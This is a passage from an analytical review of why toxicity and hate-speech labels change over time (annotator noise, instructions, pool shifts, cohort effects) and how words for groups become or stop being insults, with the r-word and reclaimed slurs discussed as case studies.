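On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the strict and relaxed labels matched for only 59 of the 100 items. The same people had read the same posts, so the change of instructions alone altered 41 labels. Many of these posts are jokes that insult a group without using an offensive word, so a rule based on words doesn't flag them. The relaxed labels matched the corpus's original labels for 86 items and the strict labels for 54. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.73 for the relaxed labels and 0.12 for the strict ones.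 Someone who compared the original labels only with the strict ones might conclude that attitudes had changed greatly in a couple of years.

Raw agreement with the original labels is much higher on the 100 Jigsaw comments, at 91 per cent for the strict labels and 92 per cent for the relaxed ones. Only nine of these comments were originally labelled toxic, so an annotator who called everything normal would also have matched 91 per cent of the labels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.27 for the strict labels and 0.46 for the relaxed ones.

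Some disagreement with old labels is unavoidable, since even the same person changes some answers. When two of the researchers relabelled the corpus's items after at least a week, they gave the same label as before only 91 per cent of the time, on average. The original labels are noisy too. Arhin and colleagues found that two-thirds of the comments in the Jigsaw data had exactly four annotators. With so few votes, a second group of four would often give a disputed comment a different label by chance.

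In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) varied only the definition given to workers and kept the examples in the instructions the same. American workers on the crowdsourcing platform Appen relabelled Davidson and colleagues' tweets, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and Facebook posts from a dataset on aggression. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether a text was toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful or any of the four. Agreement was low overall, but it varied least between repetitions under the two broadest definitions, "toxic" and "any of the four".

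Korre and colleagues then trained classifiers on the old labels and checked their predictions against both the old and the new labels. In two cases the new annotators worked from the definition that went with the dataset originally:

- A classifier trained on the hate-speech labels for the tweets was right 82 per cent of the time by the old labels and 64 per cent by the new ones.
- A classifier trained on the toxicity labels for the Wikipedia comments was right 74 per cent of the time by the old labels and 85 per cent by the new ones.

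If ageing labels were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen in both cases. The result for the tweets may instead come from a change in the answers workers could choose. The original workers could call a tweet hate speech, offensive or neither, whereas the new ones only decided whether it fitted the definition of hate. Without a separate category for crude but not hateful tweets, the new workers may have labelled some of those as hate. The numbers are also uncertain, because the paper's description of its test sets could mean either 50 or 250 items per dataset. With 50, chance could explain the rise and could almost explain the fall.

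### A task repeated after 20 years

A few researchers have repeated labelling tasks on subjects other than toxicity, using much the same instructions. For *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) looked for such cases and found only a handful. They analysed nine datasets, none about toxicity, in which annotators had judged product reviews, tweets about disasters, news videos, facial expressions and other material.

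For most of these tasks the gap between rounds was short, from a week to several months, and the results were stable when the organisers recruited annotators in the same way. In the video tasks, people chose which of a list of concepts were relevant to a news broadcast. Annotators often disagreed, with inter-rater reliability between 0.25 and 0.44, but the share who picked each concept correlated at 0.85 or more between rounds held at least three months apart. With 15 annotators per video, the averages were reliable even though individual answers were not. The facial-expression ratings came from annotators in different parts of the world, and their averages correlated poorly.

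Around 2001, researchers had 13 or 16 people rate the similarity of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10. In 2019 another team ran the task twice more on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 13 ratings per pair. The original average ratings correlated at 0.87 and 0.84 with those from the two later rounds, which correlated with each other at 0.95.

The repeat within 2019 measures how much ratings vary by chance, which the toxicity studies did not measure. Normalized xRR, calculated from the figures Inel and colleagues report, is about 0.99 between the two 2019 rounds and 0.81 to 0.84 between either of them and the original. So the ratings changed more than chance would explain, but most pairs were still in roughly the same order after two decades.

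The scores for a few pairs changed greatly. The original raters found "Maradona" and "football" closely related, as they did "Arafat" and "peace", but both pairs scored very low in both rounds of 2019. Diego Maradona had stopped playing in the 1990s, and Yasser Arafat, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994, had died in 2004, so many of the later raters may have known less about them. In the same way, later raters could find an insult that alludes to a politician or a scandal less offensive, even if the labels on most other comments don't change.

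The task still does not isolate the effect of time, because the original raters came from a different pool and had to judge all 353 pairs, while the 2019 raters could judge as many as they liked.

### The missing study

Nobody appears to have relabelled a toxicity or hate-speech dataset several years later with an unchanged protocol and a comparable annotator pool. Researchers usually relabel old datasets to answer other questions. *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, for example, relabelled a widely used sexism dataset to see whether annotators' identities and attitudes predicted their answers. In this pilot study, answers seemed to vary with ethnicity but not with the attitudes measured.

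Psychologists have come closer with everyday conduct. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), researchers asked people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to argue, kiss, sing and so on in places such as a library or a bus. They took all ten situations, 12 of the 15 behaviours and the six-point scale from a survey done 20 years earlier, so they could compare ratings over time in 26 societies. Ratings had become more permissive overall but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. An average would hide part of this change, as it would for New Zealanders' views of swear words and slurs.

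*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) reuses the 15 situations and 14 of the 15 behaviours from a 1974 study. It leaves out sleeping because people don't do it consciously. The 2023 raters were less accepting of behaviour likely to bother others because it is loud, aggressive or takes up space. However, the 1974 raters were college students, while the 2023 raters were adults recruited online, more than a third of them over 40. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing students with older people, who might have rated these behaviours differently in 1974 too.

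## How can changed norms be told apart from changed annotators or instructions?

Suppose that 55 per cent of an annotator pool would call a certain comment toxic, and that five people drawn at random from the pool vote on it. At least three of them will call it toxic 59 per cent of the time:

P(majority toxic) = 10 × 0.55³ × 0.45² + 5 × 0.55⁴ × 0.45 + 0.55⁵ = 0.593

If a pool of annotators is split 55 to 45 on an item, the majority vote of five people drawn at random will match the pool's majority with a probability of 0.593. If another five people vote a year later, the two majority labels will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.593 × 0.407, or 48 per cent, even though nobody in the pool has changed their mind. Adding annotators reduces this probability only slowly. With 25 people in each round the labels still differ more than 40 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 26 per cent.

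Labels on clear-cut comments are much more stable. If only 5 per cent of the pool would call a comment toxic, two rounds of five votes give different labels about 0.2 per cent of the time. In a dataset where one comment in ten is like the first example and the rest are like this one, chance would change about 5 per cent of the labels, nearly all of them in the disputed tenth.

Counting changed labels is a poor way to detect norm change and can mislead. Suppose the share of people who consider the disputed comments toxic rises from 55 to 65 per cent between rounds. The share of comments labelled toxic then rises from 59 to 76 per cent, but only 45 per cent of labels differ between the rounds, compared with 48 per cent if opinion had not changed. The direction of the changes is more informative. Among 100 such comments, chance alone would switch about 24 from harmless to toxic and 24 the other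 way. With the shift in opinion, the expected numbers are 31 and 14.

### Do annotators agree with their earlier selves?

Asking the same people again removes differences between annotators, but individuals are inconsistent too. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 German speakers fluent in English to decide whether 96 texts were hateful, and invited them back after at least two weeks. The 22 people who completed both rounds and passed every attention check repeated their own answers 74.5 per cent of the time (kappa 0.49). That is only about ten percentage points more often than two different annotators gave the same answer (64 per cent).

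Half of the texts appeared in the other language, English or German, in the second round. Switching languages didn't cause the inconsistency, because people repeated 77 per cent of their answers on the switched texts and 72 per cent on the others. Individuals repeated between 20 and 91.6 per cent of their answers. Tossing a coin would have produced about 50 per cent, so the least consistent person must have applied a very different standard the second time.

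If the annotators had been gradually changing their minds, those who waited longer before labelling again should have changed more answers. Abercrombie and colleagues saw no such pattern between two and eight weeks, although they had few data points. Most of the changes therefore look like noise.

The majority verdict of all 22 people was steadier than their individual answers, but it still changed for 11.6 per cent of the texts. This is a rare direct measurement of the noise floor for hate speech labels, and a second round with different people would probably have changed more verdicts. Trained annotators can be more consistent. In an earlier project on abusive language that Abercrombie and colleagues cite, experts under closer supervision reached a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier answers.

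Factual questions give much steadier labels. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers check whether descriptions of photographs, and answers to questions about them, were accurate. Six months later, three new workers rechecked 15,000 of these items, and their majority verdict matched the original for 99.3 per cent. Most of the items were accurate, so chance alone would have produced high agreement, but not that high. Crowd workers can evidently be consistent, which suggests that much of the instability in hate-speech labels comes from the question.

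### Tiredness and practice

Labels can also drift within a single project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. The work lasted from mid-March to late May. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

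Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute, and 0.65 on tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this time gap the main predictor of agreement. However, students who labelled the same tweet within a minute were probably working through the list together, and they may have talked. Long gaps were also most common in the later batches, when the students had tests and deadlines. Two of the three had begun to give the same label many times in a row, a possible sign of tiredness. Each student labelled each tweet only once, so nobody can tell whose standard changed.

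Practice can also change how people label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled AI-written dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again from scratch, all within about four weeks. The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65 per cent of the original labels for a technique reappeared. Annotators used one vague category, "liking", a quarter less and a more specific one, "labeling", almost half as much again.

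The researchers think the annotators had learned to make finer distinctions. As evidence, they gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and compared its answers with the annotators' labels for the middle set. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.536 with examples from the last round and 0.521 with examples from the first. But the same annotators had labelled the middle set, after a question-and-answer session that followed the first round. The later examples may have worked better because they reflected habits the annotators had formed by the time they labelled the middle set, whether or not those habits were more accurate.

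Either way, someone who has labelled hundreds of comments may judge the next one differently from a newcomer, with no change in norms.

### When the annotator pool changes

Suppose group A calls a comment toxic 60 per cent of the time and group B 30 per cent. If group A supplies 30 per cent of the annotators in the first round and 70 per cent in the second, the toxic share of votes rises although everybody judges as before:

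- first round: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39 per cent
- second round: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 per cent

Majority voting exaggerates the difference. With five annotators, the chance of a "toxic" label rises from 30 to 52 per cent.

Reweighting corrects for this by combining each group's rate in the second round with its share of the first pool:

adjusted rate = (A's first share × A's new rate) + (B's first share × B's new rate)

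In the example, this gives 39 per cent again, so the apparent change disappears. If group A's rate had risen to 65 per cent, the raw figure for the second round would be 54.5 per cent and the adjusted figure 40.5 per cent. Changed judgments would then account for 1.5 points of the 15.5-point rise.

Survey companies routinely weight their samples to match the population. Women made up 61 per cent of respondents to New Zealand's 2021 survey of offensive language. In that survey, 65 per cent of women and 41 per cent of men objected to the r-word when asked to imagine a criminal swearing at police in a late-evening film. The unweighted figure for all respondents would be about 56 per cent. The Broadcasting Standards Authority reported 53 per cent, after Nielsen had weighted the sample.

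The right weights depend on the question being asked. Asian New Zealanders were 11 per cent of the weighted sample in 2021 and 17 per cent in 2025, and they object to "coconut" less than other groups do. If every group's opinion had stayed the same, their larger share would have lowered the national figure by about one point. A broadcaster serving today's public should include that drop, while a researcher asking whether people have changed their minds should remove it by holding the mix of groups constant.

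Reweighting requires a record of who cast each vote, which most toxicity datasets lack. It also can't recover the answers of groups with no annotators. The 2022 relabelling of Civil Comments, for example, accepted nobody over 35. Small groups are nearly as hard to correct for, because if five people represent 30 per cent of a pool, each vote moves the result by six percentage points.

A subtler problem arises when the people sampled from a group differ between rounds. The 2018 New Zealand survey used an online panel and also sent an open link to community representatives and advice centres to reach more Māori and Pacific people. Between 2018 and 2021, objections to "coconut" in the film scene rose by 16 points among Māori respondents and by seven among New Zealand Europeans. The change in recruitment probably doesn't explain the larger rise, because the Broadcasting Standards Authority's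 2018 report mentions 1,500 panel members and 1,514 respondents in all, so the link may have added only about 14 people. But if half of the Māori respondents had come through the link, weighting by ethnicity would not have corrected for the difference in recruitment.

### When the question changes

In the Broadcasting Standards Authority's 2025 report, objections to news presenters saying "bitch" stood at 20 per cent in 2013, 25 per cent in 2018, 64 per cent in 2021 and 65 per cent in 2025. They rose by 39 points between 2018 and 2021, while objections to the word in the other eleven broadcasting situations rose by eight points at most.

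However, Nielsen added news presenters only in 2021, and none of the eleven situations in the Broadcasting Standards Authority's 2018 questionnaire involves a presenter's language. The older figures appear to come from the question about whether a word was totally unacceptable in every situation. All 23 figures for 2018 match the published answers to that question, as do 11 of the 13 figures for 2013. The other two differ by one point.

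The figures for 2021 and 2025 combine "fairly" and "totally" unacceptable for presenters alone, which is a much looser test. This table gives percentages for six of the words:

| Word | Presenter table, 2018 column | Totally unacceptable everywhere, 2018 | Totally unacceptable everywhere, 2021 | Unacceptable from a presenter, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 62 | 62 | 65 | 84 |
| c-word | 63 | 63 | 57 | 81 |
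| homophobic f-slur | 49 | 49 | 53 | 80 |
| r-word | 43 | 43 | 45 | 74 |
| f-word | 39 | 39 | 37 | 70 |
| "bitch" | 25 | 25 | 29 | 64 |

The 2021 survey asked both questions, so we can estimate how much of each rise came from switching between them. For "bitch", the same respondents' answers to the two questions differed by 35 points (64 against 29 per cent). The other four points of the rise are the change from 25 to 29 per cent on the question that stayed the same. For the c-word, the switch reversed the trend. Total rejection fell by six points between 2018 and 2021, but the presenter table shows a rise of 18.

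The mismatch dates from the 2021 report, in which Nielsen said attitudes towards presenters had hardened and described significant increases for every repeated word. In 2025 Verian reprinted the old columns and wrote that the intolerance noted in 2021 had become more pronounced. Verian's comparison between 2021 and 2025 is sound, since respondents judged presenters in both years. The table for sports commentary seems to have the same problem in its 2013 column. Nielsen added sports commentary in 2018, yet the table has 13 figures for 2013, all identical to those for presenters.

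The effect of a smaller wording change is harder to detect. Respondents judged words in "a music video" in 2018 and in "a music, hip hop or rap video" in 2021. Objections to the f-word fell by five points for these videos and by three points for interviews, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### New rules, screens and tools

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its policy on hateful conduct. One change allowed users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. An annotator following Meta's rules would have marked "Gay people are mentally ill" as a violation in December 2024 and as permitted in February 2025, whatever they thought of it. A developer who merged labels from before and after the change would be training a model on contradictory rules.

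The layout of a task can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task in which they marked the same tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Some saw both questions on one screen, for example, while others answered them separately. The share of tweets marked as hateful or offensive differed between versions, and so did the performance of models trained on the labels. Because the assignment was random, neither the date nor the annotators' backgrounds can explain the differences.

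Some annotators now also get help from language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the crowd workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used one. The share may be lower in toxicity labelling, because ticking a box takes little effort anyway, but even a modest share could change the result. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators would call a comment toxic, but a quarter of all the annotators instead copy a model that always calls it toxic. If those who copy are otherwise typical, the toxic share becomes 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55 per cent, which changes the majority label. Copied answers also agree with one another, so the new labels would look more reliable than the old ones. If the model had learned from old labels, copying could instead hide a real change in opinion.

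### When clear cases become rare

The other comments in a batch can affect how people judge each one. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Participants for whom blue dots became rare partway through began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, whereas those who saw a constant mix did not. Warning people about the effect and paying them to be consistent didn't remove it. The researchers found the same effect when people looked for threatening faces and for unethical research proposals.

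None of these tasks was toxicity labelling, but judging research proposals, like judging toxicity, involves a moral decision. An annotator who sees many death threats may not mark a sneer as toxic. If a better filter later removes the threats before annotation, the same person may start marking sneers as toxic. Researchers who relabel only disputed comments also change the mix, because they leave out most of the clear cases that surrounded those comments the first time.

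If an annotator's answer shifts because of the other items the organisers put in the batch, the shift is a change in measurement. The same process could occur across a whole society. If open racism became rare and people therefore began to call milder remarks "racist", that would be a real change in norms. Researchers can separate the two by showing old items to new annotators in the original mix, which should remove a batch effect but leave a change in society's standard.

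### Age, period and cohort

Even a well-run survey leaves a problem of interpretation. People might object to a word more because they are older (an age effect), because the times have changed for everyone (a period effect) or because of the years in which they grew up (a cohort effect). The three are tied together, since birth year equals survey year minus age. Suppose each effect is a straight line, with slopes *a*, *p* and *c*:

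objection = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Replacing birth year with survey year minus age gives

objection = (*a* − *c*) × age + (*p* + *c*) × survey year

Surveys can therefore measure *a* − *c* and *p* + *c*, but no amount of data will reveal the three slopes separately.

Suppose surveys in 2015 and 2025 both find that 40 per cent of 30-year-olds, 50 per cent of 40-year-olds and 60 per cent of 50-year-olds object to a word. One possible explanation is that the share who object rises by one percentage point with each year of age and nothing else matters. Another is that age has no effect, but the share rises by one point each calendar year and is one point lower for each later year of birth. Both explanations fit all six figures exactly, but norms changed only under the second.

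Following the same people doesn't separate changed norms from changed annotators, because the annotators grow older. Researchers need an assumption from outside the data, such as a limit on the effect of ageing. In New Zealand's 2021 survey, 31 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 objected to the f-word in the film scene, compared with 64 per cent of those aged 65 and over, a difference of roughly 0.8 percentage points per year of age. If ageing caused the whole difference, annotators who returned after four years would be about three percentage points more likely to object. The effect of ageing could be larger if a difference between generations partly offsets it.

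Sudden turns, such as the c-word's after 2021, are easier to interpret than steady trends, because ageing and generational change are both gradual.

### A crossed design

The strongest feasible study would combine anchor items, two sets of annotators and two sets of instructions. The anchor items are old comments that appear unchanged, in the same mix as before. Some of the annotators took part in the original round, and the others are new recruits chosen to resemble the original pool. The organisers randomly assign half of each set to the old instructions and half to the new ones. Each comparison then identifies something different:

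| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of one group, same instructions, same month | The noise floor |
| Old and new instructions, same kind of annotator, same month | The effect of the instructions |
| Returning annotators then and now, old instructions | Change in the same people's judgments, including ageing and practice |
| Original annotators then and new annotators now, old instructions | Change between similar pools, including generational differences and imperfect matching |
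| Returning and new annotators now, same instructions | The effect of practice, mixed with differences between the two sets of people |

Suppose 39 per cent of the original votes on the anchor items were "toxic", and the later round produces these percentages:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Returning annotators | 45 | 53 |
| New annotators | 47 | 57 |

A developer who had only new annotators and new instructions would report a rise of 18 points. The crossed design attributes ten of those points to the instructions. The other eight appear among new annotators who used the old instructions, and returning annotators who used them showed a rise of six points. Neither practice, which could affect only returning annotators, nor poor matching, which could affect only new ones, could explain both rises on its own. If both rises exceed the noise floor, a change in norms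 becomes the most likely explanation.

Finding the original annotators would be the hardest part. Twenty-eight of Abercrombie and colleagues' 30 participants came back within weeks, but in Hata and colleagues' projects, which lasted three to nine months, only about 10 per cent of the workers were still active in the final week. To get 100 annotators back several years later, a project might have to start with 1,000 and keep permission to contact them. Adding more comments would not make up for having few annotators, because a strict annotator is likely to be strict about many comments.

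The design also needs a check for changes in word meaning. If a word in an anchor item has become an insult since the first round, as "gammon" did, the result will look like norm change in both sets of annotators. Organisers can ask annotators in each round to write what they think the commenter meant. If these explanations stay the same but the labels change, people are judging the same meaning differently.

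## Why do words for groups of people become insults, or stop being insults?

Asking annotators what a commenter meant works for "gammon", because ham and an insult are easy to tell apart, but it works less well for the names of groups. "Moron" was once a diagnosis and still refers to low intelligence, so an annotator could reasonably say either that its meaning has changed or that only the contempt is new. Linguists use the term "pejoration" for a word's meaning getting worse over time. "Villain", for example, once meant a farm worker. Names for people who are looked down on seem especially prone to pejoration, and the polite names that replace them often become insulting too.

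### The euphemism treadmill

The psychologist Steven Pinker (1994) gave this cycle its usual name in *The Euphemism Treadmill*. People coin a polite word for something that embarrasses or disturbs them. Listeners gradually attach their existing feelings about the thing to the new word, and polite speakers then need another one. As he puts it, "give a concept a new name, and the name becomes colored by the concept". His examples include the sequence "Negro", "black", "African-American". Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* traces the idea to a "euphemism cycle" that Sharon Henderson Taylor described in 1974.

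If attitudes drive the cycle, a new name can't improve them for long, and renaming will stop only when the attitudes improve. Pinker proposed this as a test of equality, which we will have achieved when the names for minorities stop changing. Serano (2014), writing about terms for transgender people, had reached a similar prediction before hearing of Pinker's. The linguist John McWhorter, whom languagehat quotes in *mcwhorter on the euphemism treadmill*, agrees that opinions outlast words but considers the constant replacement healthy. Because people can change a word faster than they change their minds, he expects each new word to need replacing too.

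### From "idiot" to "intellectual disability"

The main American professional body in this field is now called the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). It has had five names, each with a different term for the condition or the people who have it:

| From | Term in the association's name |
|---|---|
| 1876 | "idiotic and feebleminded persons" |
| 1906 | "the feebleminded" |
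| 1933 | "mental deficiency" |
| 1987 | "mental retardation" |
| 2007 | "intellectual and developmental disabilities" |

Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" for three grades of intellectual disability. The psychologist Henry Goddard coined "moron" in 1910 for the mildest grade, from a Greek word for dull. All three became everyday insults, and in 1961 the association's diagnostic manual replaced them with mild, moderate and severe degrees of "mental retardation". The new term had a neutral root, the Latin for slowing down or delaying, according to The Arc, an American disability charity.

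AAIDD's *historical context* states that the leading professional bodies have agreed on the condition's three elements for more than 50 years: limited intellectual functioning, limited everyday skills, and an onset during childhood development. A change in what doctors meant by the term therefore can't explain why it became an insult.

Schools may be part of the explanation. A 1975 federal law opened American public schools to disabled children, many of whom had previously been kept out. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, other children now saw these classmates every day but did not accept them as equals, and took up the official term as a taunt. Later they applied it to anything stupid or uncool. The dates roughly fit. In *Rosa's Law* (2010), the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions wrote that use of the slur had grown over the previous 30 years, so from about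 1980. The association added "Mental Retardation" to its name in 1987, when the term was probably already becoming an insult.

*Beyond Terminology* (Ford, Acosta and Sutcliffe, 2013) describes how people with intellectual disabilities and their families led the campaign to replace the term "mental retardation". The Arc dropped the r-word from its name in 1992. In Maryland, a school recorded a girl called Rosa Marcellino under the old diagnosis, and her family persuaded the state to change its terminology in 2009. Congress followed with Rosa's Law, which President Obama signed on 5 October 2010. It substituted "intellectual disability" in federal health, education and labour laws and specified that the new term had the same legal meaning, so nobody gained or lost a benefit. It left out the Social Security Act because of committee jurisdiction. The agency that runs Medicaid changed the term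 in its regulations in 2012, and the Social Security Administration proposed the same change in 2013.

### The r-word's return

Special Olympics began a campaign against everyday use of the r-word in 2009 (Perry, 2025, *The return of the r-word*). By 2025, commentators were saying the word had come back. In *The R-word is back. But why?*, the radio host Brittany Luse (2025) said she had noticed its return over the past few years, and the podcaster Joe Rogan celebrated it as "one of the great culture victories".

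News reports quoted figures from two studies of X, formerly Twitter. *Use of the slur “r-word” triples on X* (Benton and Peterka-Benton, 2025) found that posts containing the word rose by 207.5 per cent in the two days after Elon Musk used it in a reply on 6 January 2025. It counted 312,642 such posts from 31 December to 8 January. Donald Trump applied the word to the governor of Minnesota on Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025. *“R-word” slurs triple on X after Donald Trump's Thanksgiving post* (2025), by the same researchers, found a rise of 225.7 per cent by the following day and 1,129,438 posts by 4 December.

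These figures are good evidence that the word drew two bursts of attention, but poor evidence of a lasting change. They include posts that quoted the word to condemn it, although the most widely shared posts after Trump's expressed approval of it. The second study's data begin on the day Trump posted, so the "before" period is at most one day, which was a public holiday. The report also misquotes the earlier rise as 205.7 per cent and attributes an account to Musk whose handle differs from the one in the first study. Its total is 3.6 times the earlier one, but both periods contain a spike, so the comparison doesn't show how often people use the word in an ordinary week. A sound study would follow the word for years as a share of all posts and separate insults from quotations and complaints.

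The r-word may never have fallen far out of use. Disability Scoop's *Poll Finds Widespread Use Of 'R-Word'* reports that a Harris Poll taken some years into the campaign found little change in how Americans talked. In the poll, 38 per cent of adults and 27 per cent of teenagers saw nothing wrong with applying the word to a thing or situation. Part of the comeback may therefore be prominent people writing in public what others had gone on saying in private. In New Zealand, objections to the word were higher in 2025 than in any earlier survey, so more frequent use doesn't necessarily mean wider approval.

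### Does a new name change attitudes?

Rosa's brother Nick, then 14, told Maryland's legislators, "What you call people is how you treat them." If he is right, a better name should lead to better treatment. Pinker argues the reverse, that how people are treated affects the name.

*At Last—Empirical Proof That the “R-Word” Really Must Go* asked 259 American undergraduates about their tolerance of people with intellectual disabilities. Half saw the old clinical term and half saw "person with intellectual disability". Those who saw the old term were less tolerant on all four scales: they were more willing to exclude such people, more willing to shelter them, less willing to see them make their own decisions, and less likely to see them as similar to themselves.

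The two versions differed in more than the diagnosis, though. One described people with an adjective and the other began with "person", which might have helped by itself. Students may also have taken the outdated term as a hint that blunt answers were welcome. In that case, the wording changed what they were willing to write but not their attitudes.

*The effect of changing labels denoting intellectual disability on lay people's attitudes* (Davies, Lee and Scior, 2016) compared two terms that were both in polite use. This pilot study randomly assigned 172 British adults to a questionnaire about either "learning disability", the usual British term, or "intellectual disability", and found only a few small differences between the groups. With about 86 people per version, it would often have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a change of wording.

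The two results suggest that replacing an insulting name does some good, at least on a questionnaire, and that replacing one acceptable name with another does little. Pinker would expect the benefit to fade as the new name picks up the old attitudes. Researchers could test this by repeating the student experiment after 20 years to see whether "intellectual disability" had lost its advantage.

### Names that lasted

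"Black" has been a standard term for more than 50 years, although according to the treadmill the name of a group that still faces prejudice should not last. Pinker lists it as the successor to "Negro", but many Black Americans had considered it an insult until activists took it up in the late 1960s, with slogans such as "Black is beautiful". A word with bad associations therefore replaced the polite one. "African American", which Jesse Jackson promoted from 1988, came into use alongside "Black". When Gallup asked Black adults in 2021 which they preferred, most said it didn't matter.

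Activists chose "gay" over the clinical "homosexual". By the 1990s, schoolchildren were calling anything they disliked "gay", just as they used the r-word. Much the same kind of use had made "mental retardation" unacceptable, but gay people kept their name, and many now find "homosexual" colder.

Names that outsiders impose on a group may become insults more easily than names the group adopts. Gay people went on calling themselves gay, often with pride, so other people kept hearing the word used without contempt. Doctors and schools assigned the diagnosis of mental retardation, and the people who received it campaigned to get rid of the term. A name that a group adopts can still fall out of favor. Black leaders from W. E. B. Du Bois to Martin Luther King used "Negro" with pride, but a younger generation rejected it.

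### Other reasons for new names

Some names change even though nobody has turned the old one into an insult. "Latinx" appeared as an alternative to "Latino" and "Latina" that does not specify a person's gender. Its spread depended little on the people it described, and a university that switched to it between 2019 and 2023 was not following its Hispanic students' own usage. In Pew Research Center surveys of Hispanic adults in the United States, the share who had heard of the word rose from 23 to 47 per cent over those years, while the share who used it for themselves went from 3 to 4 per cent.

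People also disagree about word order. Disability organisations promoted person-first wording, such as "person with autism", as a sign of respect. Many autistic people prefer identity-first wording, such as "autistic person", because they regard autism as part of who they are. In Britain, professionals have favoured the person-first form more than autistic adults have. An annotator trained in a hospital and an autistic annotator could therefore disagree about which phrase is rude, even if they label the data on the same day and both mean well.

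Terms for groups also change for administrative convenience. Ford and colleagues warned in 2013 against "intellectual developmental disorder", a term the World Health Organization had suggested. They feared that officials would confuse its abbreviation with one for a broader group, and that people could lose benefits as a result. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual adopted "intellectual disability" that year, but in 2022 the association made "intellectual developmental disorder" the main heading to fit the World Health Organization's classification. If "intellectual disability" one day sounds dated on official forms, that will not prove that it became an insult. The race categories on the American census have also differed at every count since 1790, according to WBUR's *Why Language About Race Changes Over Time* (2014), though a census has to add categories when new groups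 arrive.

### How a group reclaims an insult

Reclamation begins when a few members of a group defiantly use an insult for themselves. Others in the group join in, and among them the word comes to express solidarity. Outsiders then hear it from people who are plainly not ashamed of it, which makes it less effective as an insult. Outsiders eventually adopt some reclaimed words as neutral descriptions, while the friendly use of others, such as the n-word, stays inside the group.

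*The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments that tested parts of this process. Participants were more willing to call themselves by an insulting name when their group had power, but their individual power made no difference. People who had labelled themselves felt more powerful afterwards, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. The label also seemed less negative after someone had used it this way, and the increase in perceived power statistically accounted for this change.

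Galinsky's explanation, as summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, is that people who apply a word to themselves take control of it and deny it to others. If so, self-labelling should work only when the word is already an insult, and the results fit this. The Society Pages, a sociology site, notes that it worked for derogatory terms such as "queer" but not for descriptive ones such as "woman" or for names of majorities such as "straight".

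These experiments measured immediate reactions to single acts of self-labelling, but a word's reputation depends on many speakers over many years, including members of the group who reject it. The results also suggest that a group's power encourages self-labelling, which in turn adds to the group's perceived power. Experimenters can separate these effects by manipulating one factor at a time, but historians see both change together.

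"Queer", for example, meant "odd" before it became an insult for gay men in the early twentieth century. In 1990, activists in New York founded a group called Queer Nation and chanted the word at marches. Universities were soon teaching queer theory, and the Q in LGBTQ now usually stands for "queer". Over the same decades, gay people in many Western countries won legal protection and then the right to marry. Reclaiming the word may have helped them, or their rising status may have made the word safe to reclaim. Some older gay people still don't accept it because they hear the insult once shouted at them.

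### The same sentence from two speakers

Once a group has reclaimed a word, readers can no longer tell from the word alone whether it is an insult. "Typical queers, always late" is a joke if a queer woman posts it about her friends, but an insult if a hostile stranger posts it under their photograph. Her friends know she means it affectionately, but a stranger who sees her post may read it as an insult.

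Annotators of online comments are usually in the stranger's position and have to guess who is speaking. Suppose that 10 per cent of them would call the sentence toxic if they knew a queer person had written it, and 80 per cent if they knew an outsider had. With no information about the writer, 70 per cent assume an outsider in the first round of labelling. Years later, the friendly use has become more familiar and only 40 per cent do. The share of toxic votes changes as follows:

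- first round: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59 per cent
- second round: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 per cent

The majority label switches from toxic to harmless because the annotators' idea of who normally uses the word has changed, although their views on what friends or strangers may say have not. This is language shift, and a researcher who saw only the two labels could easily mistake it for growing tolerance of insults.

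Organisers can reduce the guessing by showing the conversation or specifying the speaker. Arhin and colleagues specified the speaker when they asked whether a text would still offend if a member of the group had written it. Neither remedy helps if an archive kept only the comments. A classifier that scores only the words has the same problem.

### What style guides record

Newspapers, journals and professional bodies publish style guides with rules about what to call people, and they date their revisions. These dates show when editors changed a rule, but they may not show when a word became unacceptable to the public, because public opinion may have shifted long before the revision or not at all.

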